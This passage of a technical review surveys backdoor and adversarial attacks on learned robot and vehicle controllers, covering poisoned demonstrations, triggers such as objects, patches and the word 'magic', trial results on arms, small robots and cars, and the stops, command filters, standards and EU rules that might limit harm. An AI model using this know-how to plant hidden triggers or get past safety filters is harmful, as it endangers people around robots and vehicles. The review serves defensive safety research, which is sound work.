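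The claim also covers only policies trained by reinforcement learning. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) had already reported tests on physical vehicles with backdoors in the network that finds lane markings. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) put such a network on a JetBot, a small open-source robot car, and drove it at 1 km/h. A simple program kept the car between the lines that the network reported, so the backdoor could misdirect the car even though the steering program was sound. The test counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane.

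### Later tests on vehicles and arms

Backdoors can also work in systems without a neural network. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues attacked the simple controllers that turn a car's plan into throttle, brake and steering commands. A common type of cruise control, for example, sets the acceleration using three quantities: the error in the distance to the car ahead, the accumulated error, and how fast the error is changing. Each quantity has a weight, which engineers often tune using recorded driving data.

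By altering the recordings that engineers use to choose the cruise control's settings, an attacker can lead them to settings that work well in ordinary traffic but make the car overreact when the car in front speeds up and slows down in a particular rhythm. That rhythm is the trigger. In the evaluation, which combined simulations with physical experiments, the cruise control with the backdoor crashed every time, while the one without it never did. For a lane-keeping system, the trigger was a set of patches on the road that disturbed the car's view of the lane, and 62 per cent of the vehicle ended up in the opposing lane.

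Burbano and colleagues also ran an existing tool that automatically searches for situations in which an autonomous vehicle crashes. It found one crash in 30 trials. These results show that a wider range of systems can hide a trigger, though in this study only the road patches use a trigger that works through a camera image.

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) reports the largest set of counted trials on industrial hardware, though on arms rather than mobile robots. The researchers tested two commercial models, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. People had demonstrated each task by remote control, and the researchers altered five of the demonstrations. The triggers were ordinary workshop objects lying away from the work. When one was present, the arm was meant to drop a certain item, such as a black screw, while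 lifting it.

| Task | FANUC, trigger present | FANUC, no trigger | xArm, trigger present | xArm, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting screws by colour | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Putting parts on a tray | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In total, the arms dropped the item in 36 of 40 triggered runs and did their proper job in 37 of 40 runs without a trigger. Ten runs per case are too few to compare arms or tasks, but the combined results put the overall drop rate in triggered runs at roughly 76 to 97 per cent. The study has no matching figures for arms without a backdoor, so it can't show whether the altered demonstrations made the arms slightly worse at their proper job.

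These arms use an overhead camera, so an object left in one place on the workspace keeps the same size and position in the picture, whereas a driving robot's view of a trigger changes as the robot moves. The high success rate is therefore good evidence about factory arms but weaker evidence about mobile robots.

Other hardware evidence is more limited. An and colleagues also ran their attack on a real Franka arm. Zhang, Obidov and Yang have so far tested their rough-ground trigger for legged robots only in simulation, but plan to try it on the four-legged Unitree Go1.

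### From a bare room to a warehouse or a street

In both studies, the backdoor learned in simulation persisted on a robot with noisy sensors and real motors. This answers one objection to the earlier work, that the backdoor might disappear under those conditions. Rathbun and colleagues found that their real depth images were noisier than the simulated ones, but that this had little effect on the policy.

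However, the researchers made the transfer from simulation as easy as they could. The real areas were almost the same size as the simulated ones, and flat walls kept background objects out of the picture. A warehouse, by contrast, has shelves, people, trolleys and shiny plastic wrap. Even in the test area, bright objects sometimes made the depth camera return blank patches, and a sunlit loading bay would probably cause more of them. Clutter could hide the foam shape from the policy, or include a similar shape that triggers the attack by accident. Neither study ran a robot in a busy place for long enough to find out whether this happens.

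A developer training a robot for a real warehouse would also try to make the simulator match the site. An attacker who supplied the simulator would benefit from that work without visiting the building. The close match in the Daze tests is therefore less artificial than it looks, although a working warehouse is harder to simulate accurately than an empty space with four walls.

Speed makes a bigger difference. At its top speed of 0.22 m/s, a TurtleBot3 that takes 22 pictures a second moves 1 cm between pictures. If it can recognise a patch from 1 m away, it takes about 100 pictures of the patch before reaching it, so it hardly matters if the robot fails to respond to a few of them. With the same camera, a warehouse robot at 1.5 m/s would take about 15 pictures, and a car at 50 km/h would take one or two. A trigger for a fast vehicle therefore has to work from much further away, at distances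 where the printed patches in the object-detector tests stopped working.

The harm also grows with speed and weight. A TurtleBot3 Burger weighs about 1 kg and has roughly 0.02 joules of kinetic energy at full speed, so its collisions are harmless. A loaded warehouse vehicle of 500 kg at 1.5 m/s has about 560 joules, more than 20,000 times as much. Tests on small robots show that a trigger can make a real policy drive into an obstacle, but they can't establish how a heavy vehicle would behave, because it takes longer to speed up and stop and is much more likely to have a separate system for stopping it.

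## Robots and vehicles run by large multimodal models

The TurtleBots and the Fetch ran small networks, each trained by trial and error for a single task. Vision-language-action models are much larger and can do many tasks. Most of them learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, so the hidden behaviour can be almost anything a person can demonstrate, including a long sequence of movements or a different goal.

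### How a model learns a backdoor by imitation

Imitation training makes the recorded actions more probable by reducing the model's *loss*, which is the average of

−log(probability of the action in the recording)

The loss is zero if the model is certain of every recorded action, and it rises as the model gives those actions less probability.

Suppose a model is trained on 50 recordings of an arm lifting a can and 5 of the arm knocking the can over while a mug stands nearby. If the model ignored the mug, its lowest possible loss would be 0.30, which it would reach by giving "knock it over" a probability of 5 in 55, or about 9 per cent. If it used the mug to tell the recordings apart, it could reduce the loss to zero, so training pushes it to learn the trigger.

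This calculation doesn't include what happens to the can afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the attacker had to outweigh the reward lost in a crash. Imitation learning has no such reward to outweigh, so a disastrous movement should be no harder to teach than a harmless one, as long as somebody can record it and the robot can carry it out.

### BadVLA makes the robot fail

Most tests of these attacks use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks in which a robot arm moves objects on a table. *BadVLA* attacked an OpenVLA model, which then failed every task in all four groups when a small block of pixels was added to the picture, but succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time without it.

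The trigger makes the perception module's output abnormal, and the arm's movements then depend on how the rest of the model responds. The attack doesn't train the arm to make any particular wrong movement. In the recorded paths, the arm started normally, gradually drifted off course and missed the object.

Both parts of the perception training are necessary. Removing the part that pushes triggered outputs away from normal ones cut the attack success rate from 98.8 to 1.2 per cent. Removing the part that holds normal outputs in place cut the arm's success rate without the trigger from 95.9 to 74.2 per cent.

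The attacker can't choose what the arm does instead of its task, and the paper leaves attacks with a chosen behaviour to future work.

### GoBA gives the robot a different goal

In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) taught simulated arms to do a specific task chosen by the attacker. The attacker can add demonstrations to a public dataset but knows nothing about the model and has no control over its training. The trigger was a box with a toxic warning label. Whatever the instruction, the arm was meant to pick up the box and put it on the right side of the table.

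People recorded the altered demonstrations by steering the simulated arm by hand. These demonstrations made up a tenth of the training data. The researchers tested two models, OpenVLA and π0, and measured how far the arm got with the attacker's task. The figures below are averages over LIBERO's four groups.

| | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Proper task done, clean model | 94.2% | 76.5% |
| Proper task done, backdoored model, no trigger | 94.9% | 79.6% |
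| Proper task failed, trigger present | 100% | 98.9% |
| Attacker's task attempted but not finished | 3.0% | 37.2% |
| Attacker's task completed | 97.0% | 58.4% |

When the trigger was present, OpenVLA and π0 failed at their proper tasks about equally often. But in more than a third of its triggered runs, OpenVLA went for the box and then failed to pick it up or put it in the right place. OpenVLA is also worse than π0 at its proper tasks without the trigger, so its limited skill may be making the attack less successful. If so, backdoors of this kind will become more reliable as robots become more capable. However, the two models also generate movements differently, and comparing only two models isn't enough to separate these explanations.

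Other tests support the idea that the robot's skill affects whether an attack succeeds. When the attacker's task was to pick up a knife, which was hard to grasp, OpenVLA attempted it without finishing in 59.0 per cent of runs and completed it in only 25.6 per cent. A failed attempt could still hurt someone if the robot dropped the knife.

A packet of cookies shrunk to a tenth of its normal width could still serve as a trigger, with the arm completing the attacker's task in 52.0 per cent of runs. But a model trained with one size of packet generally didn't respond to another. An object appears larger as a robot drives towards it, so an attacker would probably need demonstrations that covered a range of sizes.

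GoBA's success also seems to contradict *BadVLA*, which reported that poisoning the data alone ruined the model. The most likely explanation is that the two studies used different kinds of poisoned data. The BadVLA comparison paired the trigger with random movements, which contain no pattern to learn, whereas GoBA's demonstrations showed people competently doing one task. A coherent hidden behaviour may be easier to plant than a random one, although neither study tested this directly. The attacker still needs enough poisoned examples, since GoBA did far worse in the 1 per cent poisoning study described earlier.

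### DropVLA forces one movement

*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) targeted a single brief action, opening the gripper while the arm is carrying something. In simulation, the trigger was a red circle that appeared in the top left corner of the image once the arm had lifted an object to a certain height. An attack counted as successful if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds.

Poisoning 0.31 per cent of the 432 recordings, which is only one or two, was enough for the attack to succeed 98.7 per cent of the time. Without the circle, the poisoned model did its proper task 99.2 per cent as well as a clean one. The gripper opened after 9 milliseconds on average, but this was in a simulator that updated 500 times a second. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second delivers a new one every 33 milliseconds, so a real robot would usually need longer than 9 milliseconds just to receive a picture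 containing the trigger.

The attack depended heavily on where the trigger appeared. Changing the circle to a triangle or doubling its size made no difference, but the success rate fell from 99.5 to 85.5 per cent when the trigger was moved to the bottom right corner, and to 0.5 per cent when it was moved to the centre. *BadVLA* reports that position hardly mattered. Part of the reason may be that BadVLA counts any failed task as a successful attack, whereas DropVLA requires one exact movement at one moment.

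Xu and colleagues then tested the attack on a real Franka arm, with a blue cube as the trigger. The arm dropped the object in 20 per cent of 200 trials, which puts the true rate at roughly 15 to 26 per cent. The cube stayed in one place, but its position in the picture changed as the arm and camera moved, and they think this is why the attack succeeded much less often than in simulation. This explanation fits the much higher success rate on the factory arms described earlier, which used a fixed overhead camera. *AttackVLA* also reports a 20 per cent success rate on a real arm for TabVLA, DropVLA's earlier name, but this is apparently the same experiment, not independent confirmation.

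DropVLA is the closest of these arm attacks to the QR code example, because both target a single action that a robot uses in many tasks, which in the QR code example is "accelerate". Xu and colleagues mention braking and moving a fixed distance as other possible targets, but they tested only the gripper. A trigger's position in the camera image changes constantly as a robot drives, so the attack's sensitivity to position would be a serious obstacle unless the training data covered many positions.

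A triggered movement can also continue after the picture changes, because many models choose several steps at a time and the robot carries them all out before using a new picture. *SilentDrift*, by Xu, Shang and colleagues, describes a backdoor that exploits this by adding a small deviation to each step. If a model chose eight steps at a time and each was 3 mm off, the arm would be 24 mm off before it could correct itself. A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 75 cm during a half-second sequence.

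### Whole sequences on a real arm

*AttackVLA* compares existing attacks and adds one of its own, BackdoorVLA, which makes an arm perform a complete sequence chosen by the attacker. Success requires the arm to reproduce the whole sequence, so a run in which it merely fails its proper task doesn't count. The trigger has two parts, an object in the scene and the word "magic" in the instruction. The researchers also tested each part separately in simulation, with these average success rates:

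| Trigger | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 50.4% | 46.8% | 41.5% |
| Word only | 86.4% | 58.7% | 55.0% |
| Object and word | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% |

The word worked better than the object in all three models. The averages also combine very different results across tasks. With only the object as the trigger, OpenVLA performed the attacker's sequence 98.9 per cent of the time in one group of LIBERO tasks and 5.3 per cent in another.

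Xu and colleagues found words much less reliable as triggers for DropVLA. With 1.25 per cent of recordings poisoned, success averaged 66.7 per cent but varied greatly between training runs. At 5 per cent, words worked every time. *AttackVLA* generally poisoned 4 per cent, so the two sets of results are compatible if a word needs more altered examples than an object.

On a real Franka arm, BackdoorVLA achieved an average success rate of 50 per cent. The researchers trained one model to throw a piece of fried chicken into a rubbish can and another to put it on a plate. Without the trigger, the backdoored models did their proper task only 60 per cent of the time, so they were almost as good at the attacker's task as at their own. This test is the best evidence that a real robot can carry out a long hidden sequence, but it used both parts of the trigger, so it doesn't show that an attacker could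 start the sequence just by putting the cube in view.

### FlowHijack and newer movement generators

OpenVLA divides each part of a movement into 256 possible values and picks one, much as a language model picks a word. Newer models such as π0 use *flow matching*, which starts with a random movement and gradually changes it into a useful one. If ε is the random starting movement and A is the movement in the recording, training uses the points between them:

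A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 to 1. At each point, the network learns the direction that leads from ε to A. To generate a new movement, it starts from a random point and follows the directions it predicts until τ reaches 1.

FlowHijack, by An and colleagues, attacks this process by training the network to give wrong directions when a trigger is in view, but only early on. They argue that the process then amplifies the error.

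The mathematics makes this explanation doubtful, at least when only one movement is correct. Suppose the correct movement is 10 cm and the process starts at 0. During the first half, the attack pulls the movement towards −10 cm, so it reaches −5 cm. A perfectly trained network would then aim for 10 cm and cover the remaining 15 cm in the second half. Since the attack does work, the later directions must fail to correct the early error. The early part may settle the overall plan while the later part only refines it, as the paper's supplement also suggests. Or the altered training may also affect the later directions. The experiments don't show which is right.

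The attack can either freeze the arm in a fixed position or shift its movements slightly so that the gripper misses. With an upside-down cup as the trigger, shifting the movements made the simulated arm fail in 64 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the group of tasks. An adapted version of BadVLA caused failures in 11 to 69 per cent. These figures include some runs that would have failed anyway. In one group, the clean model failed about 15 per cent of the time.

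An and colleagues tested a real arm on ten desk and kitchen tasks. When a white bag was in the background, the arm stopped short of an ink bottle and failed to grasp it. When a cup had its lid on, the gripper closed on air beside a bowl. They write that the backdoored arm "consistently" failed when triggered but give no success rate, so readers cannot compare the result with DropVLA's 20 per cent or BackdoorVLA's 50 per cent.

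### Household agents and compromised vision modules

Some robots use a large model only to choose the next action, such as "pick up the mug", and leave the movements to other software. *BEAT* attacks agents of this kind in two simulated home environments. To make the altered examples, the researchers let an ordinary agent work until the trigger object came into view. A scripted program then took over and demonstrated the attacker's plan.

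The triggered plans took nine steps on average, and the attack succeeded up to 80 per cent of the time. The paper defines the attack as one in which the agent switches to the attacker's goal when it first sees the trigger object and pursues that goal for the rest of the run, so putting the knife back in a drawer would not necessarily stop the agent.

The experiments included GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI keeps private. *BEAT* assumes that an attacker can alter such a model through the company's fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights private doesn't rule out a backdoor in a customised version.

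The fault can also be in the robot's vision. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues describe an older attack, TrojanRobot (2024), that adds a backdoor module to the part of the system that interprets images. In one demonstration on a small physical robot arm, the trigger was a CD. The arm was told to put rubbish in a bin, but with the CD in view it tried to put the bin in the rubbish. Testing the planning software alone would not have revealed the problem, because that software was working correctly with false information.

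### Driving and drones

A car that speeds up when it sees an object is the closest parallel to the QR code example, but the evidence for large driving models is thinner than for robot arms. In the 2024 study BadVLMDriver, Ni and colleagues used a red balloon to trigger a decision to speed up in a backdoored driving model. *BEAT* describes this kind of attack as producing a single wrong output, with a trigger that looks much the same each time. BadVLMDriver shows that a large driving model can learn to connect an object with "accelerate", but it doesn't show how a moving car would behave as it approached the balloon.

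A real car makes decisions repeatedly. If a large model needs half a second for each one, a car moving at 50 km/h travels about 7 m between decisions, and the balloon looks larger each time. If the model responded to the balloon only at certain sizes, the car might accelerate once and then brake. Even a brief acceleration could be dangerous near a pedestrian, depending on the car's speed, its distance from the person and any separate braking system.

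The vehicle tests described earlier attacked lane-marking networks and simple controllers, not a large model that interprets the whole scene and chooses a driving action.

Some evidence from other robots suggests that an attacker can overcome the problem of a moving camera. BEAT's simulated agents responded to trigger objects that they saw from many viewpoints as they moved, and DGBA's varied patches worked on a real TurtleBot3. An attacker who trained a driving model on varied views of the trigger might do much better than DropVLA did on its real arm. However, the simulated agents weren't driving at speed, and the TurtleBot3 used a much smaller network.

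Drones are a larger gap, because none of these backdoor studies involved flying one. A drone can approach a trigger from above, below or either side, so its view of the trigger would vary even more than a car's.

### Attacks on models that nobody has altered

An attacker who has no access to the training process can still put something in front of the robot's camera, such as a sign with words on it. The tests by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues described earlier suggest that both the sign's wording and its colours have to suit the model.

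A printed pattern without words can have a similar effect. *TRAP* (2026) attacks models that reason step by step before they act. A specially designed tablecloth can mislead this reasoning so that a robot picks up a knife when the user has asked for an apple. *TRAP* tests the method on three models that reason in different ways.

*AttackVLA* shows how hard it can be to measure such an attack. It tested a crafted, printed patch placed in front of an arm running an unaltered π0-fast model. It reports a success rate of 42.5 per cent, meaning that the arm failed its task in that share of trials. But the paper's backdoored models failed about 40 per cent of the time even with no trigger present. If the unaltered model fails at least that often without the patch, the patch had almost no effect.

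The same method succeeded only 24.8 per cent of the time against π0-fast in simulation. A printed patch would normally do worse in front of a real camera than in a simulator, so the higher real-world figure also suggests that it includes many failures that the patch did not cause. *AttackVLA* acknowledges this general problem and calls for better ways to measure success.

The attacks make different demands on the attacker before and during the robot's work:

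| Attack | Needed beforehand | Needed in front of the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | The model and control of its training | A patch or object | The robot fails its task |
| GoBA | Some of the demonstrations | A certain object | The robot pursues another goal |
| DropVLA | Some of the demonstrations | A mark or object in a familiar part of the picture | The gripper opens |
| BackdoorVLA | Some of the demonstrations | An object, plus a word in the instruction | The robot performs a whole sequence |
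| FlowHijack | The model and control of its fine-tuning | An object in a certain state, or a background item | The arm freezes or misses |
| BEAT | The model or access to a fine-tuning service | A household object | The agent follows another plan |
| Crafted pattern | Usually a copy of the model for designing the pattern | The printed pattern | The robot fails or chooses the wrong object |
| Command sign | Wording and colours that suit the model | A readable sign | The robot follows the sign |

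More people can use signs and patterns than backdoors, because an attacker can try a sign or pattern on a robot already in use. But these attacks depend on weaknesses that the attacker didn't create and that a model update might remove. The sign or pattern also has to stay visible to the camera, so staff may notice an odd sign or tablecloth. A backdoor takes more work in advance, but its trigger can be an ordinary mug that nobody has a reason to move.

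## What can stop the robot once it is triggered

A backdoored policy can do harm only by sending commands to the rest of the robot, and a designer can add safeguards at each step between a command and a collision. Even if nobody knows the backdoor exists, software can reject the command, a limiter can cap the speed, and a safety circuit can cut power to the motors.

### A sensor that the policy can ignore

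A hazard sensor gives no protection if its readings go only to a policy that has learned to ignore them. Huang and colleagues did not interfere with the TurtleBot3's laser scanner, and the triggered robot still drove into an obstacle.

On the same robot, however, ordinary code outside the network converted the network's output into a forward speed between 0 and 0.22 m/s, so no trigger could make the robot go faster. The code also ordered a stop when the nearest distance fell below 0.16 m, but it treated this as a collision and ended the run. A similar rule that stopped the robot 0.3 m from anything ahead might well have prevented the crash without an extra sensor.

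Training a policy to respect a safety limit doesn't create a separate system either, because an attacker can train the same policy to make an exception, as *PNAct* describes.

### How much room a stop needs

A robot moving at speed v travels vt before its brakes act, where t is the delay, and then v²/(2a) while it slows down at a rate a. The total stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The numbers below are illustrations, not measurements. The top row uses the TurtleBot3's maximum speed, and the others could describe a warehouse vehicle.

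| Speed | Delay | Braking | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.5 m/s² | 0.03 m | 0.05 m | 0.08 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 1 m/s² | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 0.8 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.3 s | 1 m/s² | 0.6 m | 2.0 m | 2.6 m |

Doubling the speed from 1 to 2 m/s more than triples the stopping distance. At 2 m/s, halving the delay before braking shortens that distance by only 0.3 m, while doubling the braking strength shortens it by 1 m. However, stronger braking may throw off the load, so lowering the speed is often easier.

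The sensor has to detect an obstacle from further away than the vehicle's stopping distance. If shelves hide a crossing until the vehicle is 1.5 m away, the vehicle in the example has to approach at about 1.4 m/s or less. Braking too late to avoid a collision still reduces the impact. If the vehicle is moving at 2 m/s and detects a box only 2 m ahead, it hits the box at about 1.1 m/s, with 30 per cent of its original kinetic energy.

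A robot with a backdoor that makes it accelerate needs more room to stop than the formula gives, because it speeds up during the delay. A vehicle moving at 1 m/s that accelerates at 1 m/s² for 0.3 s needs about 1.2 m to stop, instead of 0.8 m. A person walking towards the vehicle also shortens the gap. In the example, stopping from 2 m/s takes 2.3 s, and someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers another 3.7 m in that time.

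The delay includes the time the sensor takes to detect an obstacle. The TurtleBot3's scanner turns about seven times a second, so an obstacle that appears just after a scan may go undetected for 0.14 s, almost the whole delay in the table. The policy also received only every tenth reading. At a distance of 1 m, those readings are 17 cm apart, so a chair leg can fall between them. A separate stop should use the full scan, whose readings are under 2 cm apart at that distance.

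### Stops, speed limits and command filters

The simplest independent protection is a protective stop connected to its own scanner. If anything enters a set zone in front of the robot, a safety circuit applies the brakes or cuts the motors. Adding a speed limit in the motor controller shortens the stopping distance and reduces the force of any impact.

More flexible systems check each command before it reaches the motors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes a shield, which rejects or replaces an unsafe command, from a safety filter, which changes the command as little as possible. It uses "runtime assurance" for a system that monitors a learned controller and switches to a trusted backup when the robot leaves its safe operating range. According to the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), such a system is designed separately from the main controller,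 so engineers can design it for safety and the controller for performance.

A basic filter can use the stopping formula in reverse. If the nearest obstacle is a distance D ahead, the highest speed from which the robot can still stop in time is

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2aD)

With the warehouse vehicle's delay and brakes, this gives about 1.1 m/s at 1 m, 0.7 m/s at half a metre and 0.4 m/s at 20 cm. If a triggered policy commanded full speed, the filter would lower the commanded speed, and the vehicle would slow to a halt before the box. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) does something similar for learned driving models. It uses five rules that each limit throttle, brake or steering, so an engineer can always find out which rule intervened.

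A *control barrier function* generalises the idea by limiting how quickly the robot may approach danger. Write h for the remaining safety margin and λ for a constant that the designer chooses. The filter then allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −λh

With λ at 1 per second, the filter lets a robot with 2 m to spare close in at up to 2 m/s, and one with 0.5 m to spare at up to 0.5 m/s. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that, besides correct mathematics, the filter needs up-to-date measurements, a corrective action that is physically possible, and a fallback for when its calculation fails.

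Filters have worked well on policies that were unsafe for ordinary reasons. *ShieldNN* (2020) placed one over three learned driving controllers and cut the rate of obstacle hits by 99.4 to 100 per cent. Its guarantee didn't cover hitting the edge of the road, because a filter only prevents the dangers its designers have described. In *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (2023), adding a shield that the policy had not trained with raised the share of simulated runs without a collision from 32 to 92 per cent. This is encouraging for developers who want to add protection to a downloaded policy.

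### Independent of what?

A protective system can fail along with the policy if both rely on the same faulty information. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) measured this in a driving simulator. The attack, which was not a backdoor, fed false values into the driving system to imitate the effect of a crafted patch on another car or on the road. Every drive without protection ended in an accident. The researchers then tested several protections on about 120 drives for each kind of false value.

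| Protection | Accidents prevented, false distance to car ahead | Accidents prevented, false steering | Accidents prevented, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking that used the false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own data source | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 s | 40% | 48% | 69% |

With separate data, emergency braking was completely effective against the danger it was designed for, but it made almost no difference when the car steered out of its lane. A check that kept acceleration and braking within a permitted range raised the driver's success against false distances only from 40 to 45 per cent. When both values were false, prevention was lower with the check (38 per cent) than with the driver alone (69 per cent), so an extra protection doesn't always improve safety.

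A backdoored policy is easier to guard against in one respect, because a trigger patch on the floor changes what the policy does but not the distance to the wall. A protective stop could therefore share the robot's laser scanner and still receive correct readings, as long as they don't pass through the policy first. Sharing a learned vision module is riskier. If the backdoor is in that module, a filter that relies on it to find people may miss them just when the policy misbehaves. *Towards Safe World Models* similarly warns about filters that share a corrupted camera feed with the planner.

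A safety system's settings also affect whether it stops the robot. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) tested a doctored road surface designed to steer a car out of its lane. The emergency braking on the Toyota Camry used in the tests prevented none of 10 collisions. This may be because, according to the car's manual, the system brakes only when a collision is extremely likely. That setting avoids sudden braking in normal traffic, which could itself cause an accident. Warehouse operators face the same tradeoff, because they won't keep using a vehicle that stops for every dangling strip of plastic wrap.

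Protection against sabotage also requires separate hardware, or at least software that the policy's computer can't change. *S3A* (2012) used a simple, trusted backup controller to protect a system whose complex main controller might contain malware. The backup ran on a separate chip, along with the program that decides when to switch to it. A backdoor in a policy can't rewrite other software the way malware can, but an intruder who can replace the policy might also be able to switch off a filter on the same computer.

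### A proof, but no direct test

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that a gate between the policy and the motors can protect against a hostile policy. The gate has to work out a set of permitted commands from its own information, without relying on anything the policy tells it. If the policy proposes a command outside that set, a separate fallback takes over, and the policy must have no other route to the motors. The chance of a safety violation during a run is then at most

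(α₁ + α₂ + … ) + η

where each α is the chance that the gate wrongly permits an unsafe command at that step, and η is the chance that the design's other guarantees fail, including those for the fallback. Nothing in this limit depends on the policy, so it holds even if someone replaces the policy with a malicious one halfway through.

However, these errors add up quickly. If a gate makes ten decisions a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of error each time, the limit for an hour is 3.6 per cent plus η. Wan and colleagues also show that testing proposed commands one at a time can be much weaker than it looks. With a 5 per cent error rate and independent errors, a policy that is allowed to keep proposing alternatives has a 40 per cent chance of getting an unsafe command through in 10 attempts, and a 92 per cent chance in 50.

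Poor sensors also limit what the gate can do. If a laser scanner can't tell a glass door from an open doorway, the gate can stop the robot at 99 per cent of glass doors only by also stopping it at 99 per cent of open doorways. Better software can't avoid this trade-off, but a sensor that detects glass can.

No published study appears to have tested an independent stop or command filter on a robot with a backdoored policy by showing the robot its trigger. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the triggers on their factory arms worked while "bypassing conventional dynamic safety filters", but their results include no trial with such a filter. The claim is plausible for the behaviour they planted, because dropping a screw exceeds no joint or force limit. It is weak evidence about whether a filter could stop a robot from driving into a wall.

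The closest experiment used crafted disturbances instead of a backdoor. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) reports that a shield protected simulated robots in 82.6 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the task. But part of that shield was a trained detector, which might fail against attacks it had not encountered. A direct and inexpensive test would be to repeat the TurtleBot3 trial with a simple stop connected to the laser scanner and count the collisions. The stopping-distance calculation suggests there would be few, but nobody has published such a test.

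### Harm that a stop does not prevent

Stopping is safest for a low, stable robot on wheels. A two-legged robot falls if a safety circuit cuts its power, and it could land on the person the stop was meant to protect. It needs a stop that keeps the motors on and a balance controller that works without the policy. If one network handles both walking and balance, the robot has no trustworthy controller left to keep it upright. Even a good backup may take over too late. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* describes robots with so much forward momentum that they fall whatever the backup does. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that safety filters on humanoids can fail to prevent collisions when the filters' settings don't suit the task and surroundings.

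For an arm, the right response depends on what it is doing. An arm pressing someone against a table should release them, because stopping would keep them trapped, but an arm lifting a patient out of bed must not let go. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), a shield prevented every dangerous collision in simulation. Without the shield, dangerous collisions occurred in about 20 per cent of episodes. Even with it, a simulated person walked into the stationary arm in about a tenth of episodes. The paper counts these collisions as safe, but they might not be if the arm were holding a blade or a hot tool.

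Stopping on a road can itself be dangerous. By the stopping formula, a driver following at 100 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 97 m to avoid a car that has halted in the lane. A road vehicle therefore needs a backup that can drive it somewhere safe, which requires far more sensing and software than a brake. A protective stop also can't help when the attacker wants the robot to stop, for instance in front of a fire exit. Stopping was one of the four behaviours that Huang and colleagues planted in the TurtleBot3.

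Some harmful acts involve no dangerous movement. Zhang and colleagues mention an arm that inserts a battery the wrong way round or puts an object in the wrong container. A hospital robot could deliver the wrong medicine at walking pace without touching anyone. A filter that checks only speed, force and distance would allow all of these. Catching them would require a separate system that checks the result against the intended task, such as a barcode check on the medicine.

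Finally, a backdoor can affect many robots at once because they run copies of the same policy. Suppose a warehouse has 50 vehicles, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious fault on any day. If the faults are independent, the chance that exactly five vehicles fail on the same day is about two in a billion. With a shared backdoor, every vehicle whose camera captures the trigger may fail. Protective stops might prevent all the collisions, but the halted vehicles could still fill the aisles and block an evacuation. None of the robot trials described earlier triggered more than one robot at a time.

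### Safety standards and random faults

Most safety standards for robots are designed for random part failures or human mistakes. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires a truck to detect a person in its path and stop before its rigid parts make contact. It specifies how reliable the detection system must be as a *performance level*. Level d, for example, means a chance of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour.

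A backdoor has no failure rate of this kind. It may stay inactive for a million hours and then activate every time someone shows the robot a mug, so a developer can't use a performance level to describe how safe the policy is. The protective stop is still useful because it responds to a person in the truck's path, whatever made the truck head towards them. A standard written for random faults can therefore protect against a tampered policy, as long as nobody has tampered with the stop.

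ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, also requires protective and emergency stops. Its 2025 revision added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including machines that carry people. It treats instability as a separate hazard, which matters for robots that would fall over if their power were cut. ISO 13482 mainly covers accidents and faults, not sabotage.

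### European law and deliberate tampering

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. Neither requirement mentions poisoned training data, though. A policy from the manufacturer's usual supplier may already contain a backdoor when it arrives, so checking whether the file has been altered since then would not reveal the backdoor.

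The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the older Machinery Directive remains in force until then. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) called for delaying the cybersecurity provisions until December 2027. The amendments the EU adopted in July 2026 don't include this delay, and official guidance from August 2026 still gives the January 2027 date.

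Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the rule that best fits this attack, requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with pre-trained components. However, it doesn't apply directly to most robots, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery out of the group of products that must follow the Act's detailed requirements. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission has not yet adopted them, so it is unclear how strictly they will deal with poisoned data.

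| Rule | Random faults | Deliberate tampering | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4, driverless trucks | Main concern | Not the main concern | Published |
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | Main concern | Covered where it affects safety | Revised in 2025 |
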